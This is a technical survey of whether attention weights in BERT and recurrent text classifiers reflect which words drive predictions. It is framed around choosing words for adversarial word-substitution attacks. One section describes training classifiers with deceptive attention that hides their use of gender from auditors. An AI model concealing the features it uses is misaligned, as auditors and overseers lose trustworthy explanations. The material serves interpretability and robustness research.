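BERT splits rare words into pieces, but an attacker replaces whole words, so the pieces' scores must be combined into one. Tuck and Verma add them up, so that long, complex words contribute in proportion. Yoo and colleagues average gradient scores instead. The choice can change the ranking. For example, if "unwatchable" splits into three tokens that score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.06, and "film" is a single token that scores 0.12, summing gives "unwatchable" 0.21 and ranks it above "film". Taking the mean (0.07) or the maximum (0.10) ranks it below "film".

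Summing the attention weights of a word's pieces gives the share of attention that goes to the whole word. The sum also favours words that split into many pieces, which are usually rare words. Averaging removes that advantage but can give a low score to a word with only one informative piece. Combining scores over phrases or sentences creates the same bias towards length, since longer ones contain more tokens and so receive more attention.

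### The size of the value vectors

A large weight adds little to the result if the value vector it multiplies is small. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head as

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $W^O$ is the head's part of the matrix that joins the heads. They proposed the length $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$ as a score in place of $\alpha_{ij}$.

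They compared attention weights with contributions in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token, which marks the end of each paragraph in the input, received very large weights, as did full stops and commas, but their contributions were small because their vectors were short. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary tokens it was only −0.06.

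Rarer words generally had longer vectors. The rank correlation between vector length and frequency rank was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly by shortening their vectors. A ranking by raw attention weights leaves out vector length, so it can place "the" above a word that contributes far more.

### Attention sinks

Researchers often call tokens that attract a lot of attention but contribute little "attention sinks". A softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1, even if no word in the text is useful to that head. Kevin Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that BERT's heads then put the weight on the separator as a way of doing nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator has short value vectors supports this.

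Attention sinks cause the most distortion in column sums and averages over all layers, because these include attention from every position. Grad-SAM excludes special tokens from the ranking, which removes the separator and classification tokens but not commas and full stops.

In models that process text strictly from left to right, the first tokens have an additional advantage, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If every position in a four-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can use, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 and the last receives 0.25. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout and flow have the same bias in such models, and recommend correcting for how many positions can attend to each token.

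### Mixed positions and interchangeable weights

The toy example assumed that a position keeps half of its old content in each layer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of the original word remains at its position in BERT. They computed the gradient of every hidden vector with respect to each input token and expressed its size as a share of the total. The word's own median share was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the word itself at 30% of positions.

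A last-layer weight on the position of "film" is therefore only partly a weight on the word "film". But the word's identity mostly survives. Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors, using a learned linear map and a search for the nearest input token. Most of the added content comes from neighbouring words, so raw attention should often point to roughly the right place in a text even when it picks the wrong word.

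They also proved that in a long text, an attention head's output doesn't determine its weights. Suppose two tokens have identical value vectors and receive weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Weights of 0.3 and 0.3 would give the same output, so you can't tell from the output which token received more attention. This can also happen without identical vectors, because value vectors of length $d_v$ can't all be linearly independent when the number of tokens $n$ exceeds $d_v$. If $n>d_v+1$, infinitely many sets of positive weights that add up to 1 give the same output, and these sets form a space of at least $n-d_v-1$ dimensions. In BERT $d_v$ is 64, so a 20-token review poses no problem, but a text of 215 tokens leaves at least 150 dimensions of freedom.

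To address the non-identifiability of attention weights, Brunner and colleagues split the attention matrix into a part that affects the output and a part that cancels out. They keep only the first, which they call effective attention. Its entries can be negative. In texts of up to 64 tokens, it equals the raw attention. In longer texts the two differ, and effective attention lacks the peak at the separator token that raw attention has in the middle layers. Raw weights are therefore a less reliable guide to which words to perturb in long documents.

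### How much the residual connection carries

Rollout's half-and-half rule is a guess. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, replaced it with a measurement. They split the output of the attention step at each position into a part that comes from other tokens and a part that comes from the position itself, including the residual connection, and computed

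$$r_i=\frac{\lVert\text{part from other tokens}\rVert}{\lVert\text{part from other tokens}\rVert+\lVert\text{part from position }i\rVert}$$

An analysis of BERT that included layer normalisation, which rescales each vector after the residual connection, found that on average 18.8% of a token's output came from other tokens. Raw attention weights imply 97.1%, and rollout's rule implies 48.6%. The share ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% between positions and layers, so no fixed value fits everywhere. In the toy example, when the attention matrix's share is lowered from 0.5 to 0.2, "good" still scores higher than "film", at 0.174 to 0.120. In longer texts with more layers, such a change could reorder words.

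An average of 18.8% from other tokens seems to contradict Brunner and colleagues' finding that the word's own share was already below a third after one layer, but the two measures differ. Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of the other tokens' contributions separately, while Kobayashi and colleagues first add the contributions as vectors, so opposing ones cancel. Brunner and colleagues' gradients also pass through the feed-forward network, which the 2021 measurement leaves out.

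### The feed-forward layers

The small network that follows each attention step can affect which words count, even though it processes every position separately. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* that the network's input already mixes contributions from many tokens, and the network can amplify some of them and suppress others.

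Measuring this is hard because the network is nonlinear. Suppose one token contributes 3 to a unit and another contributes −2, and the unit turns negative totals into 0. The output is 1, but applying the unit to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The 2023 method uses integrated gradients, with zero contributions as the baseline. It assigns 3 and −2 to the two tokens, which add up to the output, 1.

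With this method, Kobayashi and colleagues compared which tokens counted most before and after the feed-forward network. The difference, measured as one minus the rank correlation, averaged 0.21 over BERT's layers and was especially large in layers 3 and 9 to 11. The feed-forward network often strengthened links within compound expressions, between the pieces of a word or the words of a phrase. The residual connection and normalisation around it partly cancelled these changes.

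### Which score repairs which omission

Grad-SAM makes up for more of these omissions than its formula suggests. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a weight is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{ij}}=f(x_j)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial y_i}$$

The gradient of the label's score with respect to an attention weight has two factors. One is the value vector $f(x_j)$, and the other covers everything that happens between that attention step and the label. The gradient doesn't account for earlier layers, so a high weight in layer 12 is still credited to whichever word originally stood at that position.

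| Score | Value vectors | Mixing in earlier layers | Residual connection | Feed-forward layers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer row, column sums, overall mean | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rollout | No | Yes | Assumes half | No | No |
| Vector norms, attention only | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Vector norms, with residual connection | Yes | No | Measured | No | No |
| Vector norms, whole layer | Yes | No | Measured | Yes | No |
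| Grad-SAM | Yes | No | No | From that layer on | Yes |

Some of these repairs can be combined. For example, Abnar and Zuidema suggest running rollout on effective attention. The gradient score from the previous section accounts for every column at once, but only for very small changes to a word.

### Learning the combination from human annotations

All these formulas fix in advance how to combine the weights. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a network, ExpNet, to combine them. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the attention weight from the classification token to that token in each of the 12 heads, and the weight in the opposite direction. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these numbers into a probability that the token is important. ExpNet has only 417 parameters.

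The training labels mark the words that justify a text's category. People marked these words for hate speech. For film reviews and grammar judgements, a language model annotated the training texts and two people annotated the test texts. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of the three tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The F1 scores below measure agreement with the annotators, and the row for the best other fixed formula reports the best of ten methods.

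| Method | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best other method with a fixed formula | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Rollout did worse than random choice on film reviews, and on grammar random choice beat every method except ExpNet. The comparison also favours ExpNet because the fixed formulas had to mark the same number of tokens in every text, for example three in each film review, whereas ExpNet could vary the number. An attacker needs to rank the words, so a better measure is AUROC, the probability that a marked token ranks above an unmarked one. By that measure ExpNet led on film reviews, but some gradient-based methods were slightly better on the other two tasks.

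One direction of attention was sometimes enough. On film reviews, the classification token's weights alone reached 0.397, almost the same as the full network. On hate speech, the weights that tokens give to the classification token reached 0.503, better than the full network.

Scores can also agree with annotators without reflecting how much each word influences the classifier. The header word "posting" influenced the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, but no annotator would have marked it. A network that learns from human annotations may therefore give a low score to the kind of word an attacker most wants to find.

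### Shapley values built from attention

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, used attention to avoid the many runs of the classifier that Shapley values require. They first average the Grad-SAM products over layers and heads, without summing over positions:

$$M=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell,h}A^{(\ell,h)}\circ\max\!\left(0,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\right)$$

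Here $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. They then calculate the value of any subset $S$ of words from $M$, without a new run. Sarpong and Commey write that the rule for assigning a value to each subset is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley method, and this case supports their claim.

The simplest rule takes the entries in the classification token's row:

$$v(S)=\sum_{j\in S}M_{cj}$$

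Under this rule, a word adds the same amount to every subset, so its Shapley value is $M_{cj}$. The Shapley calculation is therefore unnecessary, and the method reduces to Grad-SAM restricted to one row.

Another rule adds $M_{ij}+M_{ji}$ for every pair of words in the subset, to capture mutual attention. It also has a short formula, because each pair's value splits equally between its two words. A variant uses the larger of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$. The equal split works here too, because the larger entry is a fixed number for each pair. Eggen and colleagues instead treated this variant as needing the full calculation over subsets, and for long texts they approximated it by sampling 100 subsets, which was unnecessary. With random sampling on long film reviews, the result was barely better than random scores.

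They tested the scores on BERT classifiers by masking the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Each figure below is the sum of the three drops in the predicted class's probability, divided by 5, so higher is better.

| Score | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | News items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Mean attention, classification token's row | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
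| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention times gradient, classification token's row | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Computing the row of $M$ takes one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling-based method, takes many runs of the classifier. The row did as well as SHAP on short reviews, better on long ones, and worse on news items. But SHAP did better on long reviews when the researchers kept only the top tokens and masked the rest.

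The comparison with Grad-SAM is more informative for designing an attention score, because the two methods use the same weights and gradients and differ only in whose attention they count. Grad-SAM counts the attention of all positions, and the other method counts only that of the classification token. Counting only the classification token raised the result by half on short reviews and doubled it on long ones. The size of the gap may partly reflect that masked texts are unfamiliar input for these classifiers, but the classification token's attention gave better results than Grad-SAM on all three datasets.

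## Whether attention weights explain a classifier's decision

People who read attention weights as an explanation assume that the most attended word is the most influential one. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that practitioners still widely use the weights to debug models, although researchers continue to dispute whether they reflect causes. The assumption needs three premises:

1. A large attention weight means that a position contributes a lot to the vector that the attention layer produces.
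2. That contribution comes from the word at that position.
3. The contribution moves the classifier's decision.

Most of the experiments that test these premises date from 2019 and use classifiers with attention pooling, which give the argument its best chance.

### Does a large weight mean a large contribution?

An attention layer multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight, so the token's contribution depends on both. BERT's separator token gets very large weights but has a short value vector. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) produced the opposite case, a tiny weight on a long vector.

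Pruthi and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide whether a Wikipedia biography was about a woman or a man, using labels that depended only on the pronouns. The classifier applied attention pooling directly to the word embeddings, so no word's vector contained information about its neighbours. After ordinary training, it put 99.2% of its attention on the pronouns and labelled every test text correctly. They then trained it with a penalty for attending to pronouns. The pronouns' share of attention fell to 0.8%, but accuracy was still 99.2%, compared with 66.8% for a classifier that never saw the pronouns. The pronouns' embeddings had grown much longer during training, and a weight of 0.008 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 0.8 on the original vector.

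Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so the experiment shows only that the premise can fail. A simple remedy, proposed by Kobayashi and colleagues, is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it multiplies in the attention layer.

### Does the contribution come from the word at that position?

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent classifiers on several datasets and compared the attention weights for each text with a gradient measure and with deletion scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. They also trained simpler classifiers that transform each word's embedding separately, so no information passes between positions before pooling. The ranges below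 cover the two categories of each dataset.

| Texts | Attention and gradient, recurrent network | Attention and gradient, no mixing | Attention and deletion, recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| News items | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Newsgroup posts on sport | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
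| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Hospital notes, anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

Attention weights agreed only modestly at best with the gradient measure and the deletion scores in the recurrent network, but agreed much more in the classifiers without mixing. Most words in a text hardly matter, so their ranking is arbitrary, which could lower τ. Jain and Wallace accept this, but such noise should affect any two scores equally, and the gradient measure and the deletion scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise would also have lowered agreement in the classifiers without mixing.

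Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, compared classifiers that mixed information between words to different extents. Some ran a recurrent network over the whole text, some mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and some did no mixing. They set attention weights to zero, largest first, until the label changed. This took far fewer removals with local mixing than with the recurrent network, and fewer still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention identified the decisive positions about as well as gradients did, or better.

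Pruthi and colleagues tested the premise more directly. They trained a recurrent classifier to avoid attending to pronouns, then set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero without changing the text. It still labelled over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent network had already passed the information to neighbouring positions. The accuracy of the classifier that doesn't mix information between positions fell to about 50% when its pronoun weights were set to zero.

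Transformers also mix information from different input words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) estimated how much each input word influenced each hidden vector. They scored how evenly this influence was spread, from 0 (one word has all of it) to 1 (every word has the same amount). With ordinary softmax attention, average scores on three datasets were 0.71 to 0.93 for recurrent classifiers and 0.48 to 0.76 for transformers. In both kinds of model, attention agreed notably better with the importance of the hidden vectors than with that of the input words.

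Other evidence supports the premise. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the attention weights of trained recurrent classifiers to a simpler classifier that processes each word on its own. Weights that favoured uninformative words would be of little use to this classifier. The table gives F1 scores.

| Weights in the word-by-word classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
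|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The copied weights worked best on all four datasets, though the gain over equal weights ranged from 0.35 for diabetes to 0.01 for short film reviews. The recurrent network computed these weights from the whole text, so they may also carry some context that the simple classifier couldn't otherwise use. Even so, the result suggests that positions with high attention weights often hold informative words.

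### Does the contribution move the decision?

Serrano and Smith tested the third premise without relying on the second, by asking whether the vectors with large weights mattered to the output, whichever words they came from. For their main results they used hierarchical networks like that of Yang and colleagues, in which the last attention layer gives one weight per sentence. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. They then repeated the test, zeroing the weight of a randomly chosen sentence instead.

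Removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a randomly chosen one, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal attention weights. But on four datasets with five or ten categories, removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted label in only about 9% to 14% of texts, even though the texts averaged just 4 to 16 sentences. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the label.

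One reason may be that several sentences give the same evidence, as "great" and "superb" did in the invented review. To allow for this, Serrano and Smith removed one item after another until the label changed, and compared several orders of removal. Removing items in order of attention often changed the label after fewer removals than a random order did. Ordering by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight was usually faster still. They tested 16 classifiers that mix information before the last attention layer. In each one, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. In classifiers that pool over all words at once, the label often changed only after they had removed all the items with large weights and many with small ones.

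Some classifiers work almost as well with uniform attention weights as with learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained versions in which every position had the same weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but by less than 0.01 on short film reviews, news items and newsgroup posts. They dropped the news and newsgroup datasets from their later tests, reasoning that attention can't explain the decisions of a classifier that works equally well without it.

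### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also argued that if attention explains a decision, different attention should lead to a different decision. One of their classifiers gave a hostile film review a 0.01 probability of being positive and attended mostly to "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same probability. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

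To find such alternatives systematically, they searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ that left the output almost unchanged. For one alternative and two categories, the problem is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{such that}\quad|\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\alpha)|\le0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to that maximum.

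When a recurrent network has mixed information across positions, very different attention weights can give almost the same prediction. In attention pooling, the output depends on the weights only through the weighted average $\sum_t\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$. Suppose the network has spread the evidence so evenly that $\theta\cdot h_t$ is 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9 at three positions. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 then give a probability of 0.956, and reversing them gives 0.949. If the evidence instead stays at one position, so that the values are 4, 0 and −1, the same reversal lowers the probability from 0.957 to 0.401.

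In the diabetes notes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot when the classifier predicted diabetes, and the search found few very different sets of weights that left the output nearly unchanged. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words almost prove the diagnosis, so the classifier has to attend to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter raised two objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. First, a network computes its attention weights from the same hidden states that it then averages, and its parts are trained together, so weights inserted by hand are not an explanation the network could have produced. Jain and Wallace concede that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the trained network. Second, the existence of another explanation does not make the first one wrong. The long film reviews average 179 words, and the classifier reduces one weighted vector per word to a single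 probability, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result.

Grimsley and colleagues (2020), whom Bastings and Filippova cite, extend the problem of inserted weights to argue that attention can't be a causal explanation at all. A causal explanation requires changing attention while keeping everything else fixed, which they argue is impossible in a deep network.

To meet their own first objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending elsewhere. For an adversarial network $a$ and the original network $b$, the loss on each text was

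$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL measures how far the attention weights diverge, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours divergence. On long film reviews, a network trained this way had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, with a JSD of 0.615. On the diabetes notes, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.690, with a JSD of 0.646.

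Even a consistently trained network can make the same predictions with very different attention weights, at least on some tasks. But the search over inserted weights made this look easier than it is. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison, inserted weights reached a given divergence with much less change in the predictions than the consistently trained networks did. Some divergence also occurs by chance. When they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, attention stayed similar on short film reviews but varied a lot on notes without a diabetes diagnosis.

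The adversarial networks' weights also worked poorly in the word-by-word classifier. On long film reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 0.700 with these weights and 0.863 with equal weights. Meister and colleagues suggest that an adversarially trained network moves information to other positions. If so, the network can attend to an uninformative word because the vector there now contains evidence from elsewhere in the review, and the second premise fails.

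### Training a classifier to hide the words it uses

Pruthi and colleagues used the same freedom for deception. They chose a set $I$ of words to hide and added a penalty to the usual loss $\mathcal L$:

$$\mathcal L'=\mathcal L-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{t\in I}\alpha_t\Big)$$

The logarithm adds $4.6\lambda$ to the loss when the hidden words receive 99% of the attention, but only $0.01\lambda$ when they receive 1%.

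They applied this to BERT and to simpler classifiers. In BERT, they penalised the classification token's attention to the hidden words. They also blocked attention between the hidden words and the rest of the text, so that other words could not absorb the information. The attention figures below are for the head that attended most to the hidden words.

| Task | Hidden words | Attention before | Attention after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy without the words |
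|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 99.7% | under 0.001% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Woman or man | Pronouns | 99.7% | under 0.001% | 100% | 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Positive or negative | The whole film review | 96.2% | under 0.01% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 50.4% |
| Admitted to graduate school or not | Rank and percentile | 28.9% | 0.6% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 68.2% |

In the third task, the researchers added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to each review, so only the review was useful for classification. BERT still classified the text well, even though its classification token gave almost no attention to the review. The simpler classifiers could not do this. The recurrent one's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when it was trained to attend less to the review.

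Developers don't train ordinary classifiers this way, which limits what the experiment implies about them. But an auditor who has to judge an unfamiliar model from its attention weights would need to know how its developers trained it before relying on that limit.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A faithful explanation reflects what the model used, while a plausible one makes sense to a reader. An explanation can be one without being the other. For example, the word "posting" was a faithful explanation for the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, but few readers would have guessed that the classifier used it.

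Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention can hide a classifier's use of gender. They gave three graduate students highlighted biographies and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction of "physician" or "surgeon". Each student saw 50 examples from each of three recurrent classifiers, one with ordinary attention, one with Pruthi and colleagues' deceptive attention, and one with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial attention. All three classifiers used gender. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with deceptive attention. They still rated the deceptive highlights 2.67 out of 4 for how well they captured what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. The adversarial attention also hid the role of gender, but it scored only 1.00 because it usually highlighted a single uninformative word, while the deceptive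 attention still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

Readers' ratings also depend on presentation. In a study by Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, five medical experts each classified 200 research articles with help from XLNet, a transformer similar to BERT. The system highlighted words according to their last-layer attention, averaged over heads. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlights 2.58 out of 5 when the weights were shown as background shading and 1.75 when they were shown as bars under the words. The weights came from the same model in both cases, so the difference in ratings is not evidence of how faithfully they explain its decisions. The experts found the model's predicted probability far more helpful, rating it above 4.

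*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) observes that researchers have studied the plausibility of attention much less often than its faithfulness. Plausibility is irrelevant to choosing which word to perturb.

### The best case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as one possible account of a decision. Some researchers define an explanation as a plausible reconstruction of a decision, much like the reasons people give for their past actions. Under that definition, finding a second set of weights that produces the same decision doesn't discredit the first, and only human readers can judge whether the first is plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter still accept that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account.

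Another defence of attention is that the debate has focused on the wrong task. Bastings and Filippova report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) argued that attention matters much less when a model reads one text than when it relates two, as in translation. Consistent with this, Pruthi and colleagues found that replacing learned attention with equal weights lowered English–German translation quality from 24.4 to 18.5 BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training failed to produce different attention weights on either question answering or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

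Even when attention is hard to replace, it may not closely track each word's influence on the output. With recurrent networks, Jain and Wallace found a rank correlation (τ) of only 0.17 to 0.30 between attention and gradients on four question-answering datasets, no better than for film reviews. Training could also reduce the translation model's attention to source words it still used, from 20.6% to 7.0%, while translation quality fell only from 24.4 to 23.7.

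Training can also make attention more faithful. Bastings and Filippova describe two attempts from 2020. Mohankumar and colleagues noticed that the hidden states of a recurrent network are very similar across positions, so they rewarded the network for making them different. Removing highly attended positions then changed the label more easily. Tutek and Šnajder used a training objective that ties each hidden state more closely to its own word. Both methods repair the second premise, but an attacker can't apply them to someone else's classifier because they require retraining it.

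Sparse attention seemed to offer another improvement. Softmax gives every position some weight. An alternative called sparsemax picks the closest set of weights that add up to 1, and many of these are usually exactly 0:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\lVert p-z\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad p_i\ge0,\ \ \sum_ip_i=1$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. If only one position has any weight, that position seems to be the reason for the decision.

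Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse attention helps explain a classifier's decisions, using three text classification datasets. They found that sparse attention pointed to a few hidden vectors but not to a few input words, because each vector still mixed information from many words. On long film reviews, attention agreed less with input importance as they made it sparser. They suspect that a network with fewer positions to attend to packs more of the text into each one. However, they cite Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions under a different measure.

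### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova consider most of this debate unnecessary. A developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction can already use saliency methods, such as gradients or deletion. These methods follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Researchers even test attention by comparing it with gradients, so they might as well use the gradients. Attention takes slightly less computation because it needs no backward pass, but computing the gradients takes one extra line of code.

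They also distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient score measures how much a small change to a word could alter the output. To estimate how much the word contributed as it stands, they recommend methods such as gradient × input, which for embedding $e_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_Y}{\partial e_i}\cdot e_i$$

If the gradient is large but at a right angle to the embedding, the output is sensitive to the word although this estimate of its contribution is zero. (Jain and Wallace's gradient measure is the absolute value of this product, because they differentiated with respect to the entry that marks which word is present.)

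A developer who wants to explain a decision needs to know what the current word contributes to it. Sensitivity is closer to what an attacker needs, which is to know how a different word would change the output. The argument against using attention as an explanation also applies to attacks, because attention estimates neither contribution nor sensitivity, and an attacker who can read the weights can normally compute gradients.

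Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have faults too. Besides the problems with deletion and with scoring words one at a time, some give unreliable results.

### What researchers have retested on transformers

Deceptive training works on BERT, and Meister and colleagues also found the weak link between attention and input words in the transformers they tested. Most later results are similar. In 2025, Eggen and colleagues ran masking tests on BERT and found that the classification token's attention weights were much better for identifying influential tokens when multiplied by their gradients.

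Eggen and colleagues also examined pairs of tokens in a few selected sentences. They compared attention weights with Shapley interaction values, which measure how much two tokens contribute jointly beyond what each contributes alone. The attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with these values. The gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights correlated better, and in more layers and heads. Eggen and colleagues suggest that attention weights mostly describe relations between tokens, many of which have no direct bearing on the label.

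Other results from recurrent networks don't apply as directly to transformers. Serrano and Smith could remove a position by setting one weight to zero, but in BERT a word affects the label through 144 tables of weights and the residual connections. They warn that self-attention with several heads may behave differently from the single layers they tested. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested only recurrent networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* adds that attention becomes more diffuse in deeper layers, making it harder to trace a prediction back to particular words.

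### Adversarial examples as a test of explanations

Attacks can also serve as a test of faithfulness. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, start from the idea that when a small change flips the label, the model's reasoning must have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. They attacked BERT and a smaller version of it by replacing words as TextFooler does, by misspelling words, and by changing details such as names and numbers. They kept only adversarial texts that the classifier labelled with at least 70% confidence. For the word scores $W$ and $W'$ before and after the attack, their measure is

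$$d=1-\frac{\tau(W,W')+1}{2}$$

where τ is a version of Kendall's τ that can handle texts with different tokens. Identical rankings give a distance of 0 and reversed rankings give 1. Manna and Sett did not test attention weights, but their results for other scores show how the measure behaves. The figures below are for BERT on short film reviews. The last column is the fall in the predicted class's probability when they removed the highest-scoring words.

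| Explanation method | Distance after word replacement | Fall after removing top words |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The two tests give conflicting results for gradients. The plain gradient changed least after an attack but found more influential words than gradient × input did. Manna and Sett present adversarial sensitivity as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. It can't be sufficient because random scores would do far better on it than the plain gradient, since their τ would average about 0, which gives a distance of 0.5.

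The test seems too strict for unsigned scores such as attention weights, even as a necessary condition. In the "Perfect performance by the actor" example, the first word could well be the most influential both before and after "Spotless" replaces "Perfect". A score that ranked it first in both texts would be right both times and still have a distance of 0 if the other words kept their order. A signed score like LIME's can reverse a word's sign when the label changes, which increases the distance. An attacker needs a useful ranking of only the original text, so low adversarial sensitivity would not rule out using attention to choose a target.

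### How much faithfulness an attack needs

An explanation should be right about all the important words, but an attack may need only one good word near the top of the ranking. Kendall's τ is a poor measure of whether a score finds such a word, because it counts every pair of words equally. A 20-word review has 190 pairs. A score that always ranks the most influential word first and puts the other 19 in random order has an average τ of 19/190 = 0.10 with the true ranking. A score that ranks the most influential word last and orders the rest perfectly has a τ of (171 − 19)/190 = 0.80. The first score would be much more useful to an attacker who can change one word.

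The modest correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiments therefore don't show how well attention identifies the first part of a text to perturb. Jain and Wallace say that attention might agree well with other measures on the top few words. Serrano and Smith's results address this question more directly. On questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the most attended sentence changed the label about five times as often as removing a random sentence (9.2% of texts compared with 1.8%), but it still left the label unchanged in most texts.

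Those figures come from setting attention weights to zero, which does less than editing the text, because replacing a word also changes the information the network has copied from it to other positions. In the recurrent pronoun classifier, zeroing the pronouns' weights had almost no effect, although replacing the pronouns themselves would have removed the evidence. This mixing of information between positions matters less if the attacker perturbs larger elements. When attention falls on a neighbour of the decisive word, scoring single words selects the wrong one, but scoring phrases or sentences may still select the right element.

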